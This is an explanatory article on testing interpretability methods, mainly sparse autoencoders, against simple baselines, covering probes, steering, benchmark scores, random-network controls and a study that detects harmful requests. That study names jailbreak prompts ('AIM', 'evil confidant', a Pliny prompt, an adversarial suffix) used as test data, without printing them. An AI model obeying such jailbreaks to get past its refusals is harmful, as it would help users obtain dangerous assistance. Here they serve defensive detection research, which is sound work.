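# Testing interpretability methods on practical tasks against strong baselines

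## Interpretability methods, the tasks they are tested on, and the basic terms

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers design a large language model's training process, but training sets the model's billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what each weight is for. Interpretability methods are meant to supply some of that missing description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of it to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

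If an interpretability method teaches someone how a model works, they should be able to use that knowledge to do something useful better than people without the method. Researchers have tested this on tasks such as using the model's internal state to classify texts, changing what the model writes, and finding a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into it. Most of these tests concern sparse autoencoders.

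### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one, appends it and repeats. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that hold one vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, for each token position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them, and researchers call the running total passed between layers the residual stream. The vector at a given token and layer is an activation.

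Information in such a model flows only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" cannot reflect which kind of bar is meant, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. Experimenters who need one vector for a whole text therefore often take the activation at the last token, where the model has processed everything before it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use the last token in most of their experiments.

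### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from activations. To build one, an experimenter labels a set of texts, 1 for those with the property and 0 for those without, runs the model on them and stores the activations. A linear probe is logistic regression on those vectors:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w holds one weight for each entry of x, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score s rises as x lies further along it. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a newspaper headline had run on the front page.

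Sharkey and colleagues stress two limits of probes. A successful probe shows that an activation correlates with a property, but the model may not use that information. A probe also finds only the properties that someone thought to label.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address the second limit, since they need no labels. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concepts than an activation has entries. The concepts occupy overlapping directions, and this works because only a few of them matter for any one token. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has two parts:

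encoder: z = φ(xE + b)

decoder: x̂ = zD + c

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder multiplies each entry of z by one row of the matrix D, adds up the results and so produces x̂, an approximation of x. E, D, b and c are learned. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the function φ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero and passes the others unchanged. Training minimises

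loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the non-zero entries of z, and λ sets the penalty for each. Some other designs achieve sparsity by penalising the summed size of the entries. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that this also shrinks the entries that remain non-zero. Others keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

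A latent is one entry of the dictionary together with its activation value in z. Many papers call this a "feature", but that word has several meanings, including the unknown thing inside the model that a latent is supposed to capture. The width of an SAE is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active per token. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with widths of roughly 16 thousand, 131 thousand and one million. One SAE with a width of 131 thousand had an L0 of 114, so on average fewer than one in a thousand of its latents were active per token.

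Latents are unlabeled after training. A second language model usually then describes each one with a phrase such as "mentions of living rooms", based on the texts on which the latent is most active.

### From latents to a probe

An SAE probe is a probe that takes a small number k of latents as input instead of the raw activation. To build one, Kantamneni and colleagues pass the training activations through the encoder and compute each latent's mean value over the texts labelled 1 and over the texts labelled 0. They keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference between the two means. Then they fit logistic regression to the values of those latents, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. In most of their experiments k was 16 or 128.

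A toy SAE with four latents shows the procedure. Suppose texts 1 to 3 are about sport (label 1), texts 4 to 6 are about something else (label 0), and the encoder gives these values at the last token:

| Latent | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Text 6 | Mean, label 1 | Mean, label 0 | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
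| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The width is 4. Thirteen of the 24 values are non-zero across the six texts, so the L0 is about 2.2. With k = 2, the procedure keeps latents A and B. It drops latent C, which has the largest values in the table, because C is equally active on both classes. It keeps B, which is inactive on every sports text, because the ranking uses absolute values and so can also select latents whose activity is evidence against the label.

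Logistic regression now takes two numbers per text as input instead of the full activation. This example uses weights of 1 for A and −1 for B and a constant of −2, all chosen for easy arithmetic. Text 1 then has s = 4 − 0 − 2 = 2 and a probability of 0.88. Text 5 has s = 1, so the classifier wrongly labels it as sport.

The ranking rule is crude in that a high activation on a single text can put a latent first. If latent D had reached 12 on text 2, its difference would have been 4 and it would have ranked first, even though it did not activate on the other two sports texts.

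### Steering and its ordinary rivals

Steering changes a model's output by editing its activations while it runs; the weights stay as they are. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks the usual method into three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector for it, and add that vector to the activations at certain layers during generation. In symbols,

x′ = x + αv

where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the mean activation over texts that contain the concept minus the mean over texts that do not. The decoder row of an SAE latent can serve as v too.

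Clamping instead holds one latent at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen encode the activation, decode it again and record the error e = x − x̂. They then replace the latent's value by α, decode the altered vector and add e back. Without that last step the edit would also delete everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If z is the latent's original value and d its decoder row, the whole procedure reduces to

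x′ = x + (α − z)d

Clamping is also an addition, but the amount added depends on how active the latent already is. With α = 10, a token where the latent's activation is 0 receives 10d, and a token where it is 8 receives 2d. Plain addition of the same direction at strength 10 would give both tokens 10d. Clamping to zero removes the latent's contribution, so experimenters use it to suppress a concept.

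People who want to change a model's behavior usually just write a prompt. For example, they can make a model bring up baseball by telling it to. In the steering benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), another language model writes such an instruction, and the experimenters place it before the user's request.

The other ordinary tool is fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of the desired output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 entries, a correction of rank 4 has 32,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16 million for full fine-tuning. LoRA and steering can need different data. In the experiments of *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), LoRA trains on full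 written completions, while the steering vectors come from a separate dataset of labelled prompts.

### AUC and the three sets of data

Kantamneni and colleagues score classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because accuracy depends on where one sets the threshold between "yes" and "no". AUC equals the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

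Suppose the toy probe scores five new texts. The three about sport score 4, 1 and −2, and the other two score −1 and −5. There are six pairs of one positive and one negative text, and the positive text scores higher in all of them except the pair −2 and −1, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With the threshold at 0, accuracy is four out of five. If we add 10 to every score, the probe classifies all five texts as sport and accuracy falls to three out of five, but the AUC stays the same because the order has not changed.

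The five texts have to be new. Experimenters divide labelled data into three sets:

- Training data determine the weights, and in an SAE probe also which latents survive the ranking.
- Validation data decide between settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the value of k, and sometimes between whole methods.
- Test data come last and supply the reported score.

If the same examples were used to choose a setting and to measure the final score, the score would be too high, because the winning setting would owe part of it to luck on those examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each method. When they had more than 128 labelled examples, they set aside a fifth for validation. When they had 13 to 128, they divided the examples into six parts, trained on five and checked on the sixth, in rotation. Their test sets held at least 100 examples each and 1,945 on average. Steering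 strength is also a setting, so it too should be chosen and scored on separate examples. Wu and colleagues generated answers to ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths, picked the best strength on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

### Tasks, internal scores and baselines

A downstream task is one that a person can state and score without mentioning interpretability, such as determining whether a headline ran on the front page, or making a model mention baseball while still answering the question. An internal score measures the method itself. One example is reconstruction error, which SAE developers have often treated as their measure of progress. Another is how well a latent's written description predicts when the latent is active.

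Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, separate four questions: whether a method recovers a specified structure, whether its descriptions make discriminating predictions, whether its explanations match computations the model performs, and whether it succeeds at a stated task. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a latent may be useful for steering even if the explanation of what it does inside the model is wrong.

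A baseline is a competing method that does the same task, and a strong baseline gets the same information, supervision and tuning effort as the method under test. For an SAE probe, the obvious baseline is logistic regression on the raw activation; for steering, it is a prompt. In research on attribution, which scores how much each part of an input mattered to an output, "baseline" can also have an unrelated meaning. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the reference value, such as zero or noise, that replaces parts of an image.

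### The missing ground truth

Researchers cannot check an interpretation of a language model directly against the truth, because nobody has a list of the concepts the model uses. With such a list, they could count how many of the concepts an SAE had found. Wu and colleagues write that there is "no ground-truth set of features to compare against", Kantamneni and colleagues make the same complaint, and Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, describe the lack of one as a persistent bottleneck.

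People cannot fill in the list by intuition, because a network may solve a problem in a way no person would guess. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, although people might have expected it to carry digits. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and if they had relied on an answer key written beforehand, they would have marked the correct interpretation wrong.

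One partial substitute is to compile a simple program into a network's weights, so that the right explanation is known in advance. Another is to generate artificial activations from features the researchers define, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) do in *SynthSAEBench*. They present their benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that an SAE design that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on the benchmark is much weaker evidence that a design will work on a real model, because the data are built to satisfy the assumptions SAEs rely on.

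Korznikov and colleagues used a setting closer to real language, a five-layer model trained on children's stories. They allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block to be active at a time, so the block's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. An SAE of the same width and sparsity, trained on the output of the middle layer's block, should have been able to find those vectors. But the cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary averaged 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, a related method that imitates the block's computation from its input, reached 0.709. The SAE's result is evidence against the assumption that a suitable width and sparsity are enough for an SAE to find the right units. However, the model was tiny and built to have such units, and ordinary language models may not be organised that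 way.

For those ordinary models, Kantamneni and colleagues propose a different kind of evidence. They argue that if SAEs advance the understanding of neural networks, SAEs should improve performance on a real task that is hard to fake. The correct labels for such a task don't depend on which concepts the model uses. For example, whether a headline ran on the front page depends only on the newspaper.

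## Why reconstruction and interpretability scores cannot replace a practical test

SAE developers usually compare designs by internal scores, which take little compute and mostly need no labelled data. These include reconstruction error, description scores, and loss recovered, which measures how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. All three can improve without the SAE becoming more useful, so developers still need to test it on practical tasks.

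### Reconstruction at a fixed L0

The squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so many papers report explained variance instead:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always output x̄ would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1. Researchers compare SAEs at the same L0, because an SAE that uses more latents per token can reconstruct better without having learned better directions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes principal component analysis as a reference point. This method re-expresses the activation in uncorrelated directions. Keeping every direction gives a perfect reconstruction, but L0 is then about the number of entries in the activation.

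Holding L0 fixed does not solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would have one latent for every activation that ever occurs, which makes it a lookup table that explains nothing.

A more realistic failure is feature absorption. Suppose the model represents "mammal" by a direction m and "pig" by a direction p, so that the activation at the word "pig" contains m + p. An SAE with one latent for each concept needs two active latents to reconstruct this. Another SAE has a "pig" latent with the decoder row m + p and a "mammal" latent with the decoder row m that is active for every mammal except pigs. It reconstructs the same vector with one latent. Its L0 is lower and its error is the same, so it scores better, but anyone who uses its "mammal" latent as a mammal detector will miss every pig. In real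 SAEs, the exceptions can be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might be active on 95% of such words and inactive on the rest.

Better reconstruction can also come from fitting noise. On artificial activations with known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matching Pursuit SAE improved its reconstruction by using the overlap between feature directions, without learning the features.

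### Loss recovered

An error in x̂ may or may not matter to the language model. To find out, experimenters insert the reconstruction in place of the activation while the model runs and measure its next-token loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. The score is

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's ordinary loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. If H = 2, H* = 2.4 and H₀ = 10, the score is 7.6/8 = 0.95. If zeros did less damage, so that H₀ was 6, the same SAE would score 3.6/4 = 0.90. A high score therefore partly reflects how destructive the zeros are.

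The loss is also an average over ordinary text. An SAE can drop information about a rare concept with almost no effect on this average, and that concept may be the one a practitioner needs. For example, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained linear probes to detect harmful requests. Using the reconstruction instead of the raw activations lowered the probes' performance by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution data.

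### Description scores and how often latents are active

Karvonen and colleagues score a latent's description by giving it to a language model with 14 new texts, four chosen because they activate the latent and ten drawn at random. The model predicts which texts activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. If none of the random texts activates the latent, a model that always answers "no" is right on ten of the 14 texts, or 71%. Other papers use equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so always answering "no" scores 50%. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

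A high interpretability score shows that the description of a latent is accurate, but the description can still be useless. A latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" could score perfectly, but a text search would find that word just as well.

The averaging can mislead too. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary SAE, which they did not train. Its activations have N entries, and its width M is much larger than N. M − N of its latents each detect one specific pair of words. The other N latents are dense, meaning active on most tokens, and do all the reconstruction. A uniform average counts every latent equally, while a frequency-weighted average counts each one by how often it is active:

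uniform score = (1/M) Σ sᵢ

weighted score = Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here sᵢ is the description score of latent i and fᵢ is the share of tokens on which it is active. Suppose N is 2,000 and M is 100,000. Each word-pair latent scores 1 and is active on one token in 100,000, while each dense latent scores 0 and is active on every token. The uniform score is 98,000/100,000 = 0.98. But a typical token activates about one word-pair latent and all 2,000 dense latents, so the weighted score is 0.98/2,000.98, or about 0.0005. Someone who looked at the latents active on a sentence would understand almost none of them.

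This SAE would be easy to detect because its L0 is about 2,001, but a real SAE could have a few dense latents and still have a normal L0. The usual sparsity penalty does not prevent this. It depends only on the average frequency, so one latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents each active on one token in a thousand.

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs on a Gemma 2 model and found that latents that were active more often tended to have worse description scores. They added a penalty on latents that are active on more than about a tenth of tokens. The uniform scores showed no clear pattern across designs. The weighted scores fell as L0 rose for nearly every design, but for SAEs with the new penalty they started to rise again at high L0. They did not conclude that the new penalty was better, because it may only split one obscure latent into several obscure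 latents that are each active less often, and they had not tested it extensively on probing or steering.

### Controls with random networks

An internal score is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be if nothing had been learned. Researchers can estimate this with a random control, replacing a learned part with something random and computing the score again.

A well-known early example involves saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the classifiers' trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that looked much the same as before and resembled the output of a simple edge detector. These maps had looked convincing because they traced the object in the picture, but they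 could not have shown what the classifier had learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this idea to SAEs by training them on transformers with random weights. Description scores did not distinguish those SAEs from SAEs trained on real language models, probably because a random transformer still receives real text. Its activations differ between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", so an SAE can learn a latent for "Tuesday" even though the transformer's weights encode nothing about days of the week. A good description score may therefore reflect structure in the text rather than anything the model computes.

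### The tests by Korznikov and colleagues

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran tests on both artificial activations and real models. For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with random strengths. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct settings for this data, a width of 3,200 and an L0 of 20.

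When all features were equally common, three of the four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. For the BatchTopK design, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions. TopK fixes the number of active latents at 20 for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. The researchers suspect TopK's stricter rule left less room for wrong solutions.

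Real features probably differ greatly in how often they occur, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with frequencies spanning several orders of magnitude. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. One would expect this from the training objective, because a rare feature adds very little to the average error.

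These data are simpler than real activations because their features occur independently. The researchers therefore also ran the four designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has correlated features. There, at an L0 of 20, the designs ranked in the same order on reconstruction and on similarity to the true directions. But TopK with an L0 of 20 explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK with an L0 of 100 explained 89%, while their average similarity to the true directions was 0.64 and 0.49. Reconstruction was therefore somewhat useful for ranking designs, but it was a poor guide to how well a given SAE had recovered the true features.

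On real models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which part of the network was random:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder may learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights, so chance largely determines which texts activate a latent. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.

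They compared these with fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, description scores, sparse probing and causal editing. Causal editing means altering latents to change one fact in the model's output while leaving related facts the same. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output that people in Paris speak French. The table gives their results, averaged over three runs, for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

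| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, 1 latent | Probing accuracy, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Description scores were also close, averaging 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder scored lower, but about 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7.

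Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say that the controls "match" fully trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses the best control for each measure (the soft-frozen decoder for reconstruction and editing, the frozen decoder for probing), and no single control does well on all of them. They also ran significance tests on 30 pairs of a trained SAE and a control, across two designs and three model layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 pairs for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one latent and in 20 for causal editing. With three runs per SAE, the lack of a significant advantage in the remaining pairs does not show that the trained SAE and the control were equal.

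The controls show how much of a score can come without learned directions. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5, so the trained SAE's single latent gained 0.221 over guessing and the frozen decoder's gained 0.192, or 87% as much. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for probing, because a probe uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder. It still gained 0.138, since among 73,728 random latents some will line up with almost any concept by luck. Its accuracy of 0.638 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from the raw activation's entries at the same layer, so it is a sensible estimate of the score without learning.

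The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting point. But a decoder row can be useful without matching a direction exactly. With 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point u is almost perpendicular to any particular direction v, so the row 0.8u + 0.6v satisfies the constraint and still has a similarity of about 0.6 with v. This leaves plenty of room for learning. A second test with a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, addresses part of this objection. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

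The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At a later layer of Gemma 2 2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These results suggest that none of the SAEs could edit facts at that layer, so they provide little evidence about whether training helps.

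Korznikov and colleagues themselves describe the work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and not as a verdict against the method.

### What SAEBench found

SAEBench was the first large attempt to see whether SAEs with better reconstruction also do better on other measures. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4 thousand to 65 thousand latents, and scored them on eight measures. Besides loss recovered, description scores, absorption and the editing test above, these include:

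- Sparse probing on 35 yes-or-no questions, such as a person's profession or the language of a text.
- Unlearning, in which experimenters suppress latents to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while keeping the rest.
- Spurious correlation removal, in which they train a classifier that confuses, say, profession with gender, and then delete the latents for gender to see whether the confusion goes away.
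- Targeted probe perturbation, in which they delete the latents for one class and check that only the probe for that class gets worse.

Reconstruction did not reliably predict the other results. The clearest case is the Matryoshka design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones to force some latents to capture broad concepts. At ordinary sparsity, it reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK but came first on five of the eight measures. ReLU, the oldest design, had the worst loss recovered, but with an unusually high L0 it was the best at probing with a single latent. Wider dictionaries generally raised loss recovered and description scores but worsened absorption and, for most designs, the removal of spurious correlations.

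Some of this disagreement may come from flaws in the other measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of the SAEBench-style measures, partly by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When experimenters deleted many latents at once, SAEs closer to the truth got lower scores. Targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting barely correlated with how close the latents' directions were to the true ones. Chanin recommends dropping both measures, so the Matryoshka design's good results on them are weak evidence in its favor. Its results on absorption, probing and editing do not have this problem.

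Sparse probing was more informative. In Chanin's test, its rank correlation with how close the learned directions were to the true ones reached 0.87 on some tasks, which suggests that probing scores partly reflect what an SAE has learned, even though random controls also score highly. But the scores did not separate SAEs well near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

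Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse probing to test whether SAEs had improved over time. They compared eight architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, when developers mostly aimed for better reconstruction at a given sparsity. Newer architectures tended to do better, but the trend was not statistically significant. A modest improvement would be hard to detect with only eight architectures, so the result does not show that progress had stopped. But developers could not cite probing performance as evidence that the gains in reconstruction had practical benefits. Chanin found the same difficulty on a smaller scale when he trained four variants of one design three times each. On several measures, a different variant scored best in each round.

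### SAEs that behave alike but learn different latents

Interpretability researchers often care about individual latents, for example when they label one and use it to steer. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with similar scores have similar latents in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each latent with at most one latent in the reference, choosing the pairs to maximize total similarity, and counted the close matches.

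With 5 million activations, loss recovered was only modestly below the reference, and with 25 or 50 million it was nearly the same. Results from probing with a single latent also changed little, and sometimes the SAE with less data did better. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. An explanation of the model based on one of these SAEs might use latents that do not exist in the other, even though the two would get similar standard scores.

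Ghosh and colleagues also give a mathematical account of when two SAEs should agree. Both must have plenty of data and reach the lowest possible loss, and only one dictionary can achieve that loss, apart from reorderings of its latents. If several dictionaries reconstruct equally well, more data cannot determine which one training finds.

A latent that matches the reference is reproducible, but it could still be wrong. The reference also depends on its random seed. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that training the same SAE with different seeds produces only about 30% shared latents, so the 29% may be close to what a second full-sized training run would have achieved.

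In the same experiments, two internal scores moved in opposite directions. Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations to be as different from one another as possible. This gave higher description scores than random selection in 79% of comparisons, but it made loss recovered worse.

### What internal scores are still good for

Reconstruction scores are useful for detecting failures. If x̂ has lost most of the activation, performance on tasks that use the reconstruction will suffer, so Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient. The scores are also precise. In Chanin's training runs, squared error separated different SAEs more clearly than any other measure, and explained variance distinguished trained SAEs from partly random ones in every comparison by Korznikov and colleagues. A developer can use these scores to spot a broken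 training run or, as Ghosh and colleagues did, to find out how much data reconstruction needs.

Description scores help people decide which latents to look at, as long as someone then checks the promising ones on new text. Smith and colleagues recommend plotting the frequency-weighted average next to the uniform average.

Korznikov and colleagues propose a minimum procedure for developers who want to use such scores to argue that a new design learns meaningful features. Developers train the three partly random controls on the same data and with the same settings as the new design, score them on every measure used in the argument, repeat with several seeds where possible, and report the gap for each measure separately. These controls reveal some misleadingly high scores, but they compare SAEs only with other SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods outperform SAEs on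 several SAEBench tasks, so even the SAE with the best score there may be a worse choice than a simpler method.

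## Choosing a practical task and deciding what its result shows

The idea of judging interpretability by its usefulness is older than SAEs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation in the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they distinguished three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on the people who would use it, doing their real work. If an explanation is meant to help doctors, experimenters measure how well doctors diagnose with it.
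- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that laypeople can do. For example, participants see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formal property such as sparsity stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Internal scores are a form of functionally-grounded evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them, and they list matching measures to real applications as an open problem. The problem is still open for SAEs, since reconstruction scores did not reliably predict the other results in SAEBench.

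Most practical tests of SAEs are close to application-grounded evaluation, but they replace the human user with a score against known labels. This makes them easy to run and repeat. But Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are needed because people often cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For instance, nobody can list every way a model might be unsafe, so someone has to inspect its reasoning. A task with a complete set of labels is fully specified, so explanations may be less necessary there.

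### What makes a task informative

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to test SAEs on a task that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an edge. They also required that a person could describe the task without referring to interpretability. A task needs room for improvement too, which theirs turned out to lack.

"Find the latent for gender" is a poor task because only someone with an SAE can attempt it. "Predict whether this biography is about a woman" is better because researchers can compare the SAE with a probe or a simple search for pronouns. Objective scoring matters because researchers who have spent months on a method may be too easily impressed by its explanations. If nobody outside the field needs the task, researchers can keep looking until they find one that suits their tool.

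Researchers can easily overlook the need to state why their method should win on a task. If they have written down the reason, a loss shows that something in their reasoning was wrong. Otherwise, defenders of the method can explain any loss by saying that the task was unsuitable.

These requirements are hard to meet together. Tasks that many people care about tend to have good solutions already, which leaves little room for improvement. There is more room in tasks such as recognising whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal, but these often lack reliable labels.

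### The harmful-intent study

Smith and colleagues chose to detect prompts in which a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. The label depends on what the user wants, not on whether the model complies. A harmful request is therefore still labeled harmful when the user adds a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's refusal.

They expected SAE probes to beat linear probes on out-of-distribution data. A linear probe has a weight for every entry of the activation, so it can pick up many small accidental patterns in the training set. An SAE probe with a few latents must rely on the most important concepts. If those are concepts such as danger and violence, they should still apply when the wording and the jailbreaks change. They did not expect SAE probes to win on familiar data, because linear probes learn directly from the labels, while SAEs learn without them.

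To test this, the researchers used different sources and different tricks for the two sets of data:

| | Training and validation data | OOD test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), a set of harmless requests that look toxic, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | The "AIM" prompt, two role-play prompts and an adversarial suffix | The "evil confidant" prompt and a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
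| Harmless rewrites | Count the words in the text; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
| Number of examples | 4,046 for training and 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The harmless rewrites contain the text of a harmful request but ask for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. A classifier that relies only on dangerous words will misclassify them as harmful. When the researchers had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training data to make generalisation harder.

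They took activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For each prompt, they used either the maximum of each value over all tokens or the values at the marker that ends the user's turn. The two methods gave similar results, as did two ways of choosing the latents.

The linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD data. A single SAE latent could not fit the training set. SAE probes with about 20 latents fit it and worked on new examples from the same distribution, but they transferred distinctly worse to the OOD data, where the researchers had expected them to have an advantage. The absolute gap was small, since probes with five or more latents were already close to the linear probe.

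The SAEs' training data was one possible reason they did worse than the linear probe. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on its activations on general text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations in which the model replied. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the study's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant further difference.

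Fine-tuning did less to restore information missing from the reconstruction. On OOD data, a linear probe lost 0.048 by using reconstructions before fine-tuning and 0.039 afterward. Unsuitable training data therefore explains part of the result, but the researchers' remedies did not remove the rest.

### The flaw that the SAE exposed

In an early version of the study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, and only the harmless prompts from Alpaca included questions, so a classifier could do well by checking for a question mark. The prompts also had other formatting differences, such as ending in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before the final comparison.

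This correction also helped the linear probe. Without it, the probe would presumably have learned the same patterns and performed worse on the OOD data. The SAE may therefore have contributed to the linear probe's score of 0.999, but comparing the final scores doesn't measure that contribution. One could measure it by giving the uncorrected data to two teams, one with only linear probes and the other with both tools, and comparing their classifiers. Smith and colleagues did not run such a test.

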